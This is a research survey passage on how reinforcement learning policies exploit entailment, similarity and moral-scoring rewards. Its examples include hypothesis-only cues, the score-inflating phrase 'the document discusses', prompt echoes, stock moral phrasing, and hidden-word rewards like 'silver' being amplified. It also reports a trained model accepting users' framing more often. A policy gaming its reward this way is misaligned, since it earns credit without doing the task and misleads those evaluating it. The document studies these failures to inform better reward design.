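A classifier can also do well without using the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone. It correctly labelled 67 per cent of pairs in SNLI and about 53 per cent in MNLI, whereas always choosing the most common label would score 34 and 35 per cent. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argues that true inference should depend on both texts. By that standard, much of these datasets does not test inference.

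The clues come from the way people wrote the data. Crowd workers received a premise and had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. They found quick ways to do it:

- For a true sentence, they made the premise vaguer. Words such as "some", "something", "various" and "animal" became signs of entailment. The SNLI instructions may have encouraged this, because their example turns two dogs running through a field into "There are animals outdoors".
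- For a sentence that might be true, they added a purpose, a cause or a superlative. "Because" became a sign of a neutral pair, and so did length.
- For a false sentence, they negated something. "No", "never", "nobody" and "nothing" became signs of contradiction.

Some workers wrote true sentences by deleting words from the premise, which also helps explain the overlap cue. In SNLI, 8.8 per cent of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2 per cent of the others. If the three labels are equally common, such a hypothesis is entailed about 96 per cent of the time.

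Replacing the crowd workers with a language model doesn't remove the clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) used language models to write new hypotheses. Classifiers given only hypotheses reached 64 and 72 per cent on SNLI, which suggests that GPT-4 leaves clues much like those of human workers.

In a benchmark, such clues inflate a classifier's accuracy. They matter more in a reward, because the policy writes the hypothesis. It can't change the premise, but it can add words that raise the entailment score and avoid words that lower it. A classifier that relies on these clues would score short, general sentences too high. It would score an answer that gives reasons too low, since "because" is a clue for a neutral pair, and would do the same to a warning such as "never sign without reading the accounts", since "never" is a clue for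 a contradiction. These effects on a policy are inferences from the classifiers' behavior.

An entailment classifier can also credit vague answers without making an error. If one claim entails a weaker claim, every premise that entails the first also entails the second. "Her business partner lied about the accounts" entails "Her business partner lied", which entails "Somebody lied". Each claim is at least as likely to be true as the one before and tells the reader less. A sentence that is always true, such as "Either he lied or he didn't", follows from every premise. Removing the word clues from the training data would not remove this advantage.

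The cues don't affect all classifiers equally. In tests by Ravuru and Srivastava, RoBERTa still relied on word overlap but did not respond to three cues for contradiction that BERT relied on. Neither model responded to "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although this combination had one of the clearest links with contradiction in the data. Counting words in a training set is therefore not enough to show what a classifier has learned from it.

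In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested whether current large language models use the clues. They took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen in training. Two other language models wrote hypotheses in two styles, one imitating MNLI and one avoiding the best-known clues, and volunteers checked the labels. The eight models tested included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7.

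On intact pairs, the models scored 93 to 98 per cent when the hypotheses had no clues and 98 to 100 per cent when they imitated MNLI. The difference appeared when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted words and measured how much performance survived. Their measure is

R = 100 · (score after deletion − chance) / (score before deletion − chance)

so a model that falls from 93 to 63 per cent, with chance at 33, keeps half of its above-chance performance. Without nouns, the models kept 50 to 75 per cent on the MNLI-style pairs and 37 to 57 per cent on the pairs without clues. When only nouns and verbs remained, so that words like "not" and "some" had gone, the order reversed: 42 to 59 per cent against 62 to 74. The reversal is good evidence that the models were using those small words.

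The high scores on intact pairs suggest that a large model uses the clues mainly when it has little other information. The pairs were easy, though, and most had only one human annotator. On MNLI, which is harder, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 scored 93.6 per cent on pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right and 87.4 per cent on the rest. Large models are therefore better scorers than BERT in this respect, but they lack the speed and low cost that made small classifiers attractive.

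Language models can also be swayed by whether they already believe the hypothesis. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) replaced premises with random ones, so that the hypotheses no longer followed. Language models still answered "entailment" more often when they considered the hypothesis true. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) argues that this bias does harm only when the model doesn't already accept the premise as true. That would usually be the case for premises about a user's private circumstances, since the model can't have learned about them in training. A policy might then gain reward with statements that everybody accepts, whatever the user asked.

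### When the premise is a long document

Each premise in HANS is a single sentence, but when a classifier scores a summary, the premise is a whole article. A longer premise has more sentences to copy, and the classifier is correct to reward each copy because the article entails it. A longer premise also contains more of the words a new sentence might use, so more false statements satisfy the lexical overlap rule. For example, an article that names two companies and mentions a lawsuit contains all the words needed to say that the wrong company sued.

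*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) examined two entailment models built to check the faithfulness of summaries. FactCC predicts whether an article entails a summary, and DAE predicts whether the article entails each grammatical link between the summary's words. On news summaries from 16 systems, FactCC's scores correlated at 0.36 with human ratings of faithfulness and at 0.59 with density, which measures how long the copied stretches are. DAE's correlations were 0.38 and 0.76.

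Part of that correlation is legitimate, because a summary that copies long stretches of the source usually is faithful. Density alone predicted the human ratings about as well as DAE did. When Durmus and colleagues compared only systems that were faithful and used their own words, FactCC and DAE identified which of two systems humans had rated as more faithful only 38 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Across all 16 systems, they had been right about 80 per cent of the time. A policy that learns to summarise in its own words would move into the range where these scores are least reliable.

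The same pattern appeared in dialogue. An entailment model scored whether replies agreed with a Wikipedia passage, and its scores correlated more strongly with density (0.51) than with human judgments (0.37).

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tried to raise factuality scores on purpose. They collected the summaries that each metric scored highest, looked for word pairs that were unusually common in them, and built the phrase "the document discusses" from these pairs. This fragment contains no facts. On SummaC-Conv, which uses an NLI classifier, and on three metrics with specially trained models, the phrase alone scored over 0.2 points higher than the average for the real summaries. Adding it to the end of a summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15. A reinforcement learning run could find such a phrase in a similar way, by trying many answers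 and keeping what scores well.

Copied sentences also raised scores. Ramprasad and Wallace added random sentences from the source to summaries that contained an error. Under most of the metrics, this raised the score at least as much as having a person correct the error. A metric that averages over sentences can produce this result. A false sentence that scores 0.1 gives an average of 0.1 on its own, but 0.78 with three copied sentences that score 1. The higher score is mistaken credit because the summary still contains the false sentence, so it doesn't follow from the source as a whole, even though each copied sentence does.

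The negation clue also affected scores in this setting. Two of the specially trained metrics, MiniCheck and UniEval, often gave lower scores to summaries that were reworded with "not" but kept the same meaning.

Nearly all of these tricks failed on GPT-4o-mini, a prompted language model, but its background knowledge caused some errors. When Ramprasad and Wallace gave it source documents altered to contradict well-known facts, it scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1 per cent of cases, compared with 0.2 per cent for unaltered documents. The error is rare, but it would matter for fiction, disputed claims or recent news. Background knowledge can also make it hard to tell whether a model uses the premise at all. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from yes-or-no questions in biomedicine, the models they tested kept 64 to 89 per cent of their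 above-chance performance.

### When the premise is a prompt

A prompt is less suitable than an article as the premise in an entailment test, because many prompts are questions. Questions are neither true nor false, so strictly speaking nothing follows from them. The classifier still returns a score, even though its training pairs may have included few premises of this kind.

Prompts that state facts create a different problem. Suppose the user writes "My friend's business partner lied to her. What should I do?" A perfect classifier would label the reply "Your friend's business partner lied to her" as "entailment", since it repeats part of the prompt. It would label "Tell her what you know and how sure you are" as "neutral", because advice has to add something the user did not already say. A more accurate classifier would therefore only make the repetition score higher than the advice more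 consistently.

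## Moral scores and stock moral phrasing

If the scorer compares the answer with a fixed moral standard, repeating the prompt no longer raises the score. Researchers have built such standards from embeddings since 2019, mainly to study which moral attitudes language models learn from human text.

### The Moral Choice Machine

Jentzsch and colleagues introduced the Moral Choice Machine in 2019, and Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019), in *BERT has a Moral Compass*, rebuilt it with a newer encoder. It scores an action, such as "kill people", in four steps:

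1. Put the action into a question: "Should I kill people?"
2. Embed the question (q) and two opposite answers, "Yes, I should" (a) and "No, I should not" (b).
3. Subtract one cosine from the other: bias = cos(a, q) − cos(b, q).
4. Do the same with the other templates, such as "Is it allowed to kill people?", and average the ten results.

A positive bias marks the action as something to do, a negative one as something to avoid.

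The action appears in neither answer, so shared words can't distinguish one action from another. Under the word-counting formula k/√(nm), "Should I kill people?" and "Should I help people?" both score 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08, because both share "should" and "I" with each answer. Any difference in the encoder's scores has to come from what it learned about "kill" and "help". But adding "not" changes the overlap. "Should I not lie?" also shares "not" with the second answer, so its score is 0.58 − 0.75 = −0.17, which pushes it towards "no" even though not lying is good.

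Schramowski and colleagues checked the scores against a word-association test, which measures whether a verb's embedding lies closer to positive or to negative words. The correlation was 0.73 with the Universal Sentence Encoder and 0.88 with Sentence-BERT. This is weak support for a moral score, because both measures come from embeddings and the comparison involves no human judgments. The verbs were also chosen from the positive and negative extremes of a similar association measure, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

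### MoralDirection

Two years later the same group replaced the pair of answers with a single axis, which they called MoralDirection. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, chose a set of good, neutral and bad actions, such as "help", "lie" and "steal". They put each verb into several question templates and averaged the embeddings, which gave one vector uᵢ per verb. Principal component analysis then found the direction in which these vectors differ most. With ū as the average of all the verb vectors, it is the vector m of length 1 that maximises

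Σᵢ ((uᵢ − ū) · m)²

The moral score of any text is the position of its embedding u along this axis:

score(u) = u · m

They divided all scores by the largest absolute value, that of "kill people", so that the actions they tested fell between −1 and 1.

Principal component analysis uses no moral information, so the axis is moral only if the chosen verbs differ mainly in how people value them. The first component explained about 26 per cent of the variation with the selected verbs and about 15 per cent with random verbs. The scores from random verbs correlated only moderately with human answers, or not at all.

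This time the check involved people. In one study 29 students, and in another 234 crowd workers, answered "yes" or "no" to moral questions about actions with and without context. The scores correlated with their answers at 0.78 and 0.79. Some individual scores were still far off:

| Action | MoralDirection | Students | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
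| Stealing money | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The encoder used some context, since it distinguished "killing time" from "killing people". In another test on 966 pairs of short statements, MoralDirection picked the more acceptable one 84 per cent of the time.

Schramowski and colleagues also used the score to steer GPT-2 without changing the model's weights. At each step, they scored the text so far together with each candidate for the next token, and removed candidates whose score fell below a threshold. For non-toxic prompts, the chance that at least one of several continuations was toxic fell from 29 per cent with the filter off to 7 per cent with a threshold of 0.

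A threshold of 0.5 also made the text more positive. One prompt ends with the speaker "99 percent sure it was someone being an". Ordinary GPT-2 sometimes continued with an insult, while the filtered continuations included "angel in my life" and "honest person". One example is weak evidence, but it illustrates how selecting by a moral score can favour pleasant words over words that fit the context.

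### Negation, rewording and other languages

*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) tested MoralDirection in English, German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese. With plain average pooling, most models' scores correlated weakly or not at all with the earlier human answers. After Sentence-BERT training on MNLI, the entailment dataset in which shared words usually predict the label, the correlations rose to between 0.74 and 0.86 in all five languages.

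Those figures come from short, templated phrases. Hämmerl and colleagues then scored film subtitles and read the translated pairs whose scores differed most. An English model gave "Traitors like you!" a positive score, probably because "like you" sounds friendly, while a German model scored the translation negative. A multilingual model rated the German "Pures Gift" (pure poison) at 0.65, probably because it resembles the English word "gift". The same model gave "Ich erwürg dich!" (I'll strangle you!) 0.90, for no obvious reason. Because these examples come from the pairs that differed most, they show what kinds of error occur but not how often.

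Average pooling helps to explain the reliance on single words. With token vectors h₁ to h_T, it gives

u · m = (h₁ · m + … + h_T · m) / T

so the text's moral score is the average of its tokens' scores. One strongly positive or negative word can decide the result unless the network changes that word's vector to suit its context.

Hämmerl and colleagues ran into the same problem with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a survey that psychologists use to compare moral attitudes. They removed "not" or "never" from two statements and "a lack of" from two more, then reversed the sign of the scores. Other statements condemned something in strongly negative words, and the models scored the condemnation itself as bad. Hämmerl and colleagues also reworded many of these. Even then, no model reproduced the average pattern of human answers.

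A reward with this fault would discourage plain speaking. Advice about a lie usually has to mention the lie, and the word "lied" would lower the score. General praise of honesty would avoid this penalty because it contains no such word.

### Why a stock phrase would pay

The encoders in these tests are several generations old, and newer ones recognise many negations that they missed. A better encoder would not fix a more basic weakness, which is that the reward ignores the prompt. If x is the prompt, y the answer, v the value statement and e(·) the encoder, the reward is

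R(x, y) = cos(e(y), e(v))

The prompt x does not appear on the right-hand side, so the answer that scores highest on one prompt scores highest on every prompt. The same is true of MoralDirection when it scores the answer alone.

In the running example, the value statement is "Be honest, fair and kind". The scores below, calculated with the word-counting formula, show which answers such a reward favours.

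| Answer | Score against the value statement |
|---|---|
| "Be honest, fair and kind." | 1.00 |
| "It is important to be honest, fair and kind to everyone." | 0.87 |
| "Tell her what you know and how sure you are. Be honest, fair and kind." | 0.71 |
| "Tell her what you know and how sure you are." | 0 |
| "So, should you tell your friend that her business partner lied?" | 0 |

Adding the stock phrase raises the good answer's score from 0 to 0.71, and then deleting the advice raises it to 1.00. An answer that contains all three value words and j other content words scores √(3/(3 + j)), so each additional content word of advice lowers the score.

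The prompt echo in the last row gets no reward here, though it scored 1.00 against the prompt. Unlike an echo, which has to copy different words for each prompt, the stock phrase contains none of the prompt's words, so removing those words before scoring would leave it unchanged.

A trained encoder would narrow the gap, because advice to tell a friend the truth is related to honesty. But the stock phrase means almost the same as the value statement, so even a perfect measure of similarity should give it a high score. Entailment has the same problem, because "It is important to be honest, fair and kind to everyone" entails "It is important to be honest". As with exact copies, the problem comes from the choice of texts to compare rather than from the scorer.

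A longer value statement would make the shortcut harder to find. Three words from a statement with 100 different content words would score √(3/100), or about 0.17. An answer that recited the whole statement would still get the highest score.

### Moral judgment and similar wording

An answer can apply a moral principle without using any of its words. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that language models learn meaning from which words appear together, whereas moral judgment depends on pragmatics, or what a statement conveys in its particular situation. The paper calls this mismatch the "pragmatic dilemma". Two of its examples, "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed", have almost nothing in common on the surface, yet the dataset labels both as subversion of authority.

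They trained BERT to assign such headings and compared this with judging whether a text's sentiment is positive or negative. On short moral rules, BERT learned its training examples almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones. They then reduced the headings to two classes and increased the training data from 1,000 examples to 210,000. Accuracy on new sentiment examples approached 100 per cent, but accuracy on new moral examples improved only slightly on one dataset and not at all on the other.

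Liu and colleagues conclude that a model needs to have seen a very similar situation before it can judge a new one. To test this, they fine-tuned two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, to write moral rules and judgments. For each new situation, they ranked a sample of training situations by similarity to it, mainly by comparing the model's internal vectors. In 91 to nearly 100 per cent of cases, the model assigned a higher probability in the new situation to outputs from the more similar half of the sample than to those from the less similar half.

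The evidence fits the argument but doesn't prove it. People often disagree about which moral heading applies, and inconsistent labels would also produce a model that memorises its training data and fails on new examples. The sentiment task also behaved less differently than the argument suggests, since only about half of its ten most supportive training examples had the same label as the test example. All of this work used supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show what a policy would learn from a similarity reward.

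Two pieces of advice can rest on the same principle and share no words, as "return the extra change" and "tell her he lied" both rest on honesty. This matters for a reward that measures closeness to a principle, because only general wording can be close to it in every situation. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), which compares moral considerations listed by models with those listed by people, treats cosine similarity as only a rough measure of proximity. It uses a language-model judge that reads the considerations in context to decide whether they mean the same thing.

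### Policies trained on moral reasoning

No published experiment appears to have trained a policy on an embedding or entailment score for morality, so stock moral phrasing under such a reward is still a prediction. The experiments below rewarded moral reasoning using keywords, scoring rubrics or language-model judges rather than embeddings.

An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, came closest to rewarding moral words. They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model to choose between two actions in a dilemma, with a separate run for each of three ethical frameworks. A choice that fitted the framework earned 3 points, one that went against it lost 1, and an unclear answer lost 3. Each keyword from the framework's list that appeared in the reasoning added 0.3 points, up to a maximum of 2.

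The cap keeps keywords from making up for a wrong choice, since a wrong choice with the maximum keyword bonus earns 1 point and a right choice with no keywords earns 3. But An and Du used groups of four answers, and when all four make the same choice, their scores differ only by keywords. Training then favours the answer with the most keywords, however poor its reasoning.

On unseen dilemmas, the score for utilitarian choices rose from 0.207 to 0.964. The score for deontological choices, which follow duties and rules, peaked at 0.657 and then fell. Training for virtue ethics brought no improvement. These scores measure only the model's choices, so they don't show whether its reasoning filled up with keywords. An and Du suggest "semantic-aware metrics" as one possible improvement. An embedding reward would be such a metric, but it would have the weakness described above unless it also took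 the prompt into account.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (*Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, 2026) used rubrics that people wrote for individual dilemmas. Each rubric lists points that a good answer should cover and faults it should avoid. A small judge model, trained to imitate GPT-5's rulings, decided which items applied to an answer. The reward was the weighted share of good points covered minus the weighted share of faults. Because the rubric changes with the dilemma, no single phrase can satisfy every rubric.

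The average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.37 to 0.53 after training with GRPO, or to 0.67 with DAPO, a later variant. Zhang and colleagues then examined one dilemma, in which a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities for praising a poor dress. They printed six answers from models trained with three algorithms. All six analysed the situation, listed the pros and cons of two options, and recommended an honest but constructive review and a private message to the brand.

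The answers follow a formula, but they aren't stock moral phrasing, because they discuss a specific blogger and brand. The comparison includes no answer from an untrained model, so training may not have produced the template. In a separate analysis, high-scoring answers to moral dilemmas clustered more tightly than high-scoring answers to maths problems. That analysis used MiniLM embeddings, whose distances depend partly on shared words, and answers to the same dilemma tend to repeat its vocabulary.

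In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) used a language-model judge to reward the moral reasoning of agents playing a cooperation game. Singh suggests that in small models, such rewards may select for moral language rather than moral behaviour.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on style. The study paired each of 156 dilemmas from four classic novels, including *Les Misérables*, with five ethical frameworks, making 780 prompts. A Gemma model with about 4 billion effective parameters wrote eight answers to each prompt, then compared every pair of them in both orders. The answers it judged to be better argued earned more reward. Before training, when the model gave the same verdict in both orders on a pair of human-written arguments, its preference matched people's 78.5 per cent of the time.

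They also used what they call masked thinking, in which the model reasons in a hidden section before it answers and the training step ignores that section's tokens when it computes the gradient. This masking does not remove any words from the text before scoring.

Commanding words such as "must" and "should" became more frequent between the first and second pass through the dilemmas. They increased by about one standard deviation, or a quarter of that after adjusting for longer answers, while words such as "because" and "though" declined. "Must" and "should" had the strongest link with reward of all the style features tested, so the judge's preferences probably caused much of the change.

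The model did not settle on a fixed set of moral phrases. Its eight answers to the same prompt became about 10 to 12 per cent less similar to one another. Kantian vocabulary fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand even when the prompt asked for a Kantian argument. The judge was given the dilemma along with both answers, so an answer that ignored the dilemma would probably lose. A similarity reward based only on a value statement does not check whether the answer addresses the dilemma.

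The visible answers grew from 780 to 1,078 words over training, while the hidden reasoning shrank from 392 to 265. A length penalty compared each answer with the other seven in its group, so it could not stop all eight from growing together. In a second run without masking, most of the growth was in the hidden reasoning.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the trained model on dilemmas and advice requests from other sources:

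| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Answer accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and more consistent without judging better, and it accepted the user's framing more often. A larger judge with fixed weights also measured an increase in acceptance, though its rates were much higher both before (54.3 per cent) and after (58.6 per cent) training. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that when a model earns reward for reaching a verdict, the easiest premise to use is the one the user has supplied. They ran each version of the training only once, but in all three versions the model became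 more consistent without judging better.

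## How reinforcement learning finds and amplifies a wording shortcut

A scorer that overrates shared words affects the policy only if the policy writes answers that exploit the error and training then makes them common. A rough calculation can show how easily this happens.

### Sampling

GRPO can reinforce only what the policy writes. Suppose that 2 per cent of the answers to a prompt are echoes. If the policy draws its answers independently, a group of 8 contains at least one echo with probability

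1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.15

A training step that covers 100 prompts would then produce about 15 groups containing an echo. The probability that a group contains at least one echo rises to 28 per cent with 16 answers per prompt and 73 per cent with 64.

If a model never echoes the prompt, training has no echo to reinforce. Language models give almost every text some tiny probability, though, so in practice it matters whether an echo turns up before the run ends. If one answer in 100,000 is an echo, a run of 12,800 answers has about a 12 per cent chance of containing at least one.

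A similarity reward probably makes the shortcut easier to find, because the policy doesn't have to repeat the whole prompt by chance before its score rises. An answer that repeats three of the prompt's words tends to outscore one that repeats two, so training can move toward full repetition gradually.

### Reinforcement

GRPO converts each score r into an advantage, which determines how hard training pushes that answer's probability up or down. In the standard version, it subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

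A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation)

In a group where seven answers score 0.4 and one echo scores 0.9, the mean is 0.4625 and the standard deviation is 0.165. The echo's advantage is therefore 0.4375/0.165, or about 2.6 (exactly √7), while each of the other answers gets an advantage of −0.38.

If the echo had scored 0.41 instead, its advantage would still be √7. When one answer in a group of G scores d higher than the others, which are all tied, it is d(G − 1)/G above the mean, and the standard deviation is d√(G − 1)/G. Dividing the first by the second cancels d and leaves √(G − 1). Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, note that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive constant, leaves all the advantages unchanged. Stretching cosine scores over a wider range therefore makes no difference to GRPO unless the developer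 also adds other rewards to the similarity score or sets scores below a threshold to zero.

The calculation assumes that the other seven answers tie exactly, which real scores seldom do. If they are spread evenly from 0.37 to 0.43, an echo at 0.9 still has an advantage of 2.6, but an echo at 0.41 has only 0.46, while the best ordinary answer gets 1.5. A small lead can still win in the long run if it favours echoes on every prompt while the other differences average out. (Some software computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G, which turns 2.6 into 2.5. Many versions also add a small constant to the denominator, which weakens the effect of very small leads.)

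*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows how the advantage of a rewarded answer shrinks as rewarded answers become more common. If rewards are either 1 or 0 and a share p of the answers receive 1, the advantage of a rewarded answer is √((1 − p)/p). That is 2.6 when one answer in eight is rewarded, 1 when half are, and 0.38 when seven in eight are. In that last case, the update pushes hardest against the one unrewarded answer, whose advantage is −2.6. Once all eight answers echo the prompt and receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the reward no longer pushes the policy.

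Mroueh also proves that the share of rewarded answers settles above its level in the reference model, as long as it starts above zero. Mroueh calls this share the probability of success, but the proof also covers answers rewarded by mistake.

### Restraint

The KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model. If training maximises the average of R − β · KL, the best possible policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to

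π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where π_ref(y) is the answer's probability under the reference model. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) derives this formula and notes that physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

If an echo earns 0.5 more reward than every other answer, the formula multiplies its odds by exp(0.5/β). An echo rate of 2 per cent, or odds of 2 to 98, rises to 75 per cent at β = 0.1, where the multiplier is about 148, but only to about 5 per cent at β = 0.5, where the multiplier is 2.7.

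These figures assume that all answers other than echoes score the same, that training reaches the optimum, and that the policy can adjust the probability of each answer freely. They also use the raw reward, whereas GRPO uses normalised advantages. Vojnovic and Yun show that this changes the optimum, as does the way GRPO estimates its penalty, which makes it act like a KL divergence measured in the opposite direction. Their formulas for a question with two possible answers, applied to the same 2 per cent echo, give much higher rates:

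| Optimum | Echo rate at β = 0.1 | Echo rate at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward, lead of 0.5 | 75% | 5% |
| Raw reward, lead of 0.01 | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| GRPO, groups of two, any lead | 90% | 52% |
| GRPO, very large groups, any lead | 99% | 81% |

With raw rewards, a penalty of ordinary size suppresses a lead of 0.01. GRPO discards the size of the lead before it applies the penalty, so in this idealised case the small lead is as harmful as the large one. Vojnovic and Yun calculate that both leaving out the division by the standard deviation and correcting the penalty together restore the standard optimum. They also note that a widely used training library had a default β of 0.04, at which the reward largely determines the outcome.

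Starting out rare also does little to stop an echo from spreading. With raw rewards and a lead of 0.5, an echo that starts at 2 per cent of answers grows to half of them once β falls to 0.13. An echo that starts at 0.1 per cent reaches half when β falls to 0.07.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with rewards that are sometimes wrong. In its model, the penalty pulls the log-odds of a bad answer back towards their starting value with a strength of β times the distance they have moved. Log-odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 1, so the pull balances a constant push from the reward before echoes reach 100 per cent. With a small β, that balance point can be very close to 100 per cent.

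### Small errors in the reward, large errors in the policy

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, made the general argument before GRPO existed. A learned reward can be accurate on its test set and still fail in training, because the policy moves towards the texts that the reward gets wrong. They identify three sources of wrongly high rewards:

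- Annotators mislabel a whole group of examples.
- Some irrelevant feature happens to accompany good quality in the data.
- The data contains no examples of a certain kind of text, so the reward's behaviour on such text is arbitrary.

They tested each with Sudoku, where a program can check whether a grid is valid. A small model received the first part of a completed grid and had to write the rest. Its reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely the grid was to be valid. To simulate mislabelling, they put 500 invalid grids among the 500,000 "valid" training examples and made those 500 the only grids that ended in 7. The classifier was right on 99.3 per cent of its test set, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that they tried. A generator trained to imitate the "valid" examples, including the mislabelled ones, completed 74.7 per cent of grids correctly. The generator trained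 by reinforcement learning ended about 85 per cent of its grids in 7 and never got more than 15 per cent right, although its average reward exceeded 0.8.

For the irrelevant feature, Pang and colleagues used data in which nearly every invalid grid repeated a number among its last nine cells. The classifier was 99.9 per cent accurate. The generator learned to avoid such repeats, but 92.8 per cent of its grids without them were invalid. For missing data, every grid in the classifier's training set ended in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 in 1,000 that ended in another digit. The reward again rose above 0.8 while fewer than 10 per cent of the grids were valid.

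The same thing happened with ordinary text. Pang and colleagues trained a reward to score each word of a translation by how likely it was to be error-free, using Chinese–English translations in which experts had marked the errors. The experts had accepted 98.3 per cent of the ellipses ("..."). During training, the share of translations with an ellipsis rose above three-quarters, and quality as measured by BLEU fell from 23.1 to 21.0 at best. In another run, the model favoured the word "conduct", which made up 0.01 per cent of the data and was nearly always correct there. It then wrote that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence". In a third run, it overused "in accordance with". The exploited phrase varied between runs, so banning one known phrase might only lead the policy to another.

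One of their tasks used a reward similar to an entailment reward. A classifier judged whether a summary was faithful to every article in a group, with 79 per cent accuracy on held-out data. The shortest summary in its training data had seven tokens, but after reinforcement learning, more than 90 per cent of the summaries had at most two. Pang and colleagues concede that a nearly empty summary can count as entailed, so the failure came from both the lack of such short summaries in the training data and the advantage that entailment gives to summaries that say little.

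They also trained a German–English translator on BLEURT, a learned quality metric whose training data included very few repetitive translations. The BLEURT score rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but translations of long inputs became more and more repetitive, even with the larger KL weights they tried. BLEURT gave very repetitive translations an average score of 42.7 and normal ones 42.3, which suggests that it failed to penalize repetition but doesn't clearly show that it rewarded it.

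Pang and colleagues aimed to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. In the Sudoku runs, they chose the KL weight that gave the highest reward on validation data, which favours exploiting the reward. But the word-overlap shortcut fits their account well. In the data that encoders and entailment classifiers learn from, texts that share words usually share meaning, and that data may lack examples of questions used as premises.

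### Hidden rewards for single words

Researchers have since tested directly whether a policy finds a rewarded word that nobody mentions to it. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments by that AI company on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The model wrote short texts under explicit rules, such as "Do not use any commas", and earned a visible reward for following them. It earned a hidden reward if the text contained the word "silver". With w as the weight of the hidden part, the total was

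(1 − w) · visible + w · hidden

The prompts never contained "silver", but the model learned to use it. The share of texts containing the word stayed near zero at first, then rose to about half over roughly 20 steps.

Prime Intellect studied the effect of the starting rate by asking for a story about an ancient forest and rewarding a different word in each run.

| Word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half of the stories had it |
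|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that no word is too rare for training to amplify. The results support this for words that appear in as few as about one story in 600, but not for much rarer words. The lowest rates are also uncertain. All six percentages match whole numbers of stories out of 640, so the figure for "Tuesday" may come from a single story.

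How much the policy could still gain from the visible task also mattered:

| Visible reward | Its course during training | Steps until half of the texts had "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every rule | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass the easiest rule | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

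When the visible reward was out of reach or already at its maximum, "silver" was the main difference between answers. Banning the letter "v" sped up the hack, even though "silver" contains it, because the ban made the visible reward harder to improve. An instruction not to write about metals also sped up the hack, cutting the time from 64 steps to 41. When similarity is the only reward, no other reward competes with the shortcut.

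In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that a policy exploited some rewarded features much sooner than others, which bears on prompt echoes. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on instruction-following and health questions. A language model scored the answers, and each run added a hidden bonus for one feature: certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a particular format. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight runs. It began exploiting the word bonus at step 116 on instruction-following and step 91 on health questions, but the self-praise bonus only at steps 478 and 460.

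On both datasets, the policy exploited the bonus earlier when the feature was more strongly linked to real success, though each dataset contributes only three points. Wang and colleagues measured this link over the first 60 steps as the ratio of the odds that a successful answer had the feature to the odds that an unsuccessful one did. The setting mattered a lot for blessing phrases, which the policy took up at step 68 on health questions but never on instructions.

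Relevant answers usually repeat some of the prompt's words, so policies should learn early in training to echo the prompt. Whether they also learn stock moral phrasing early would depend on how often good answers to the training prompts already contain it.

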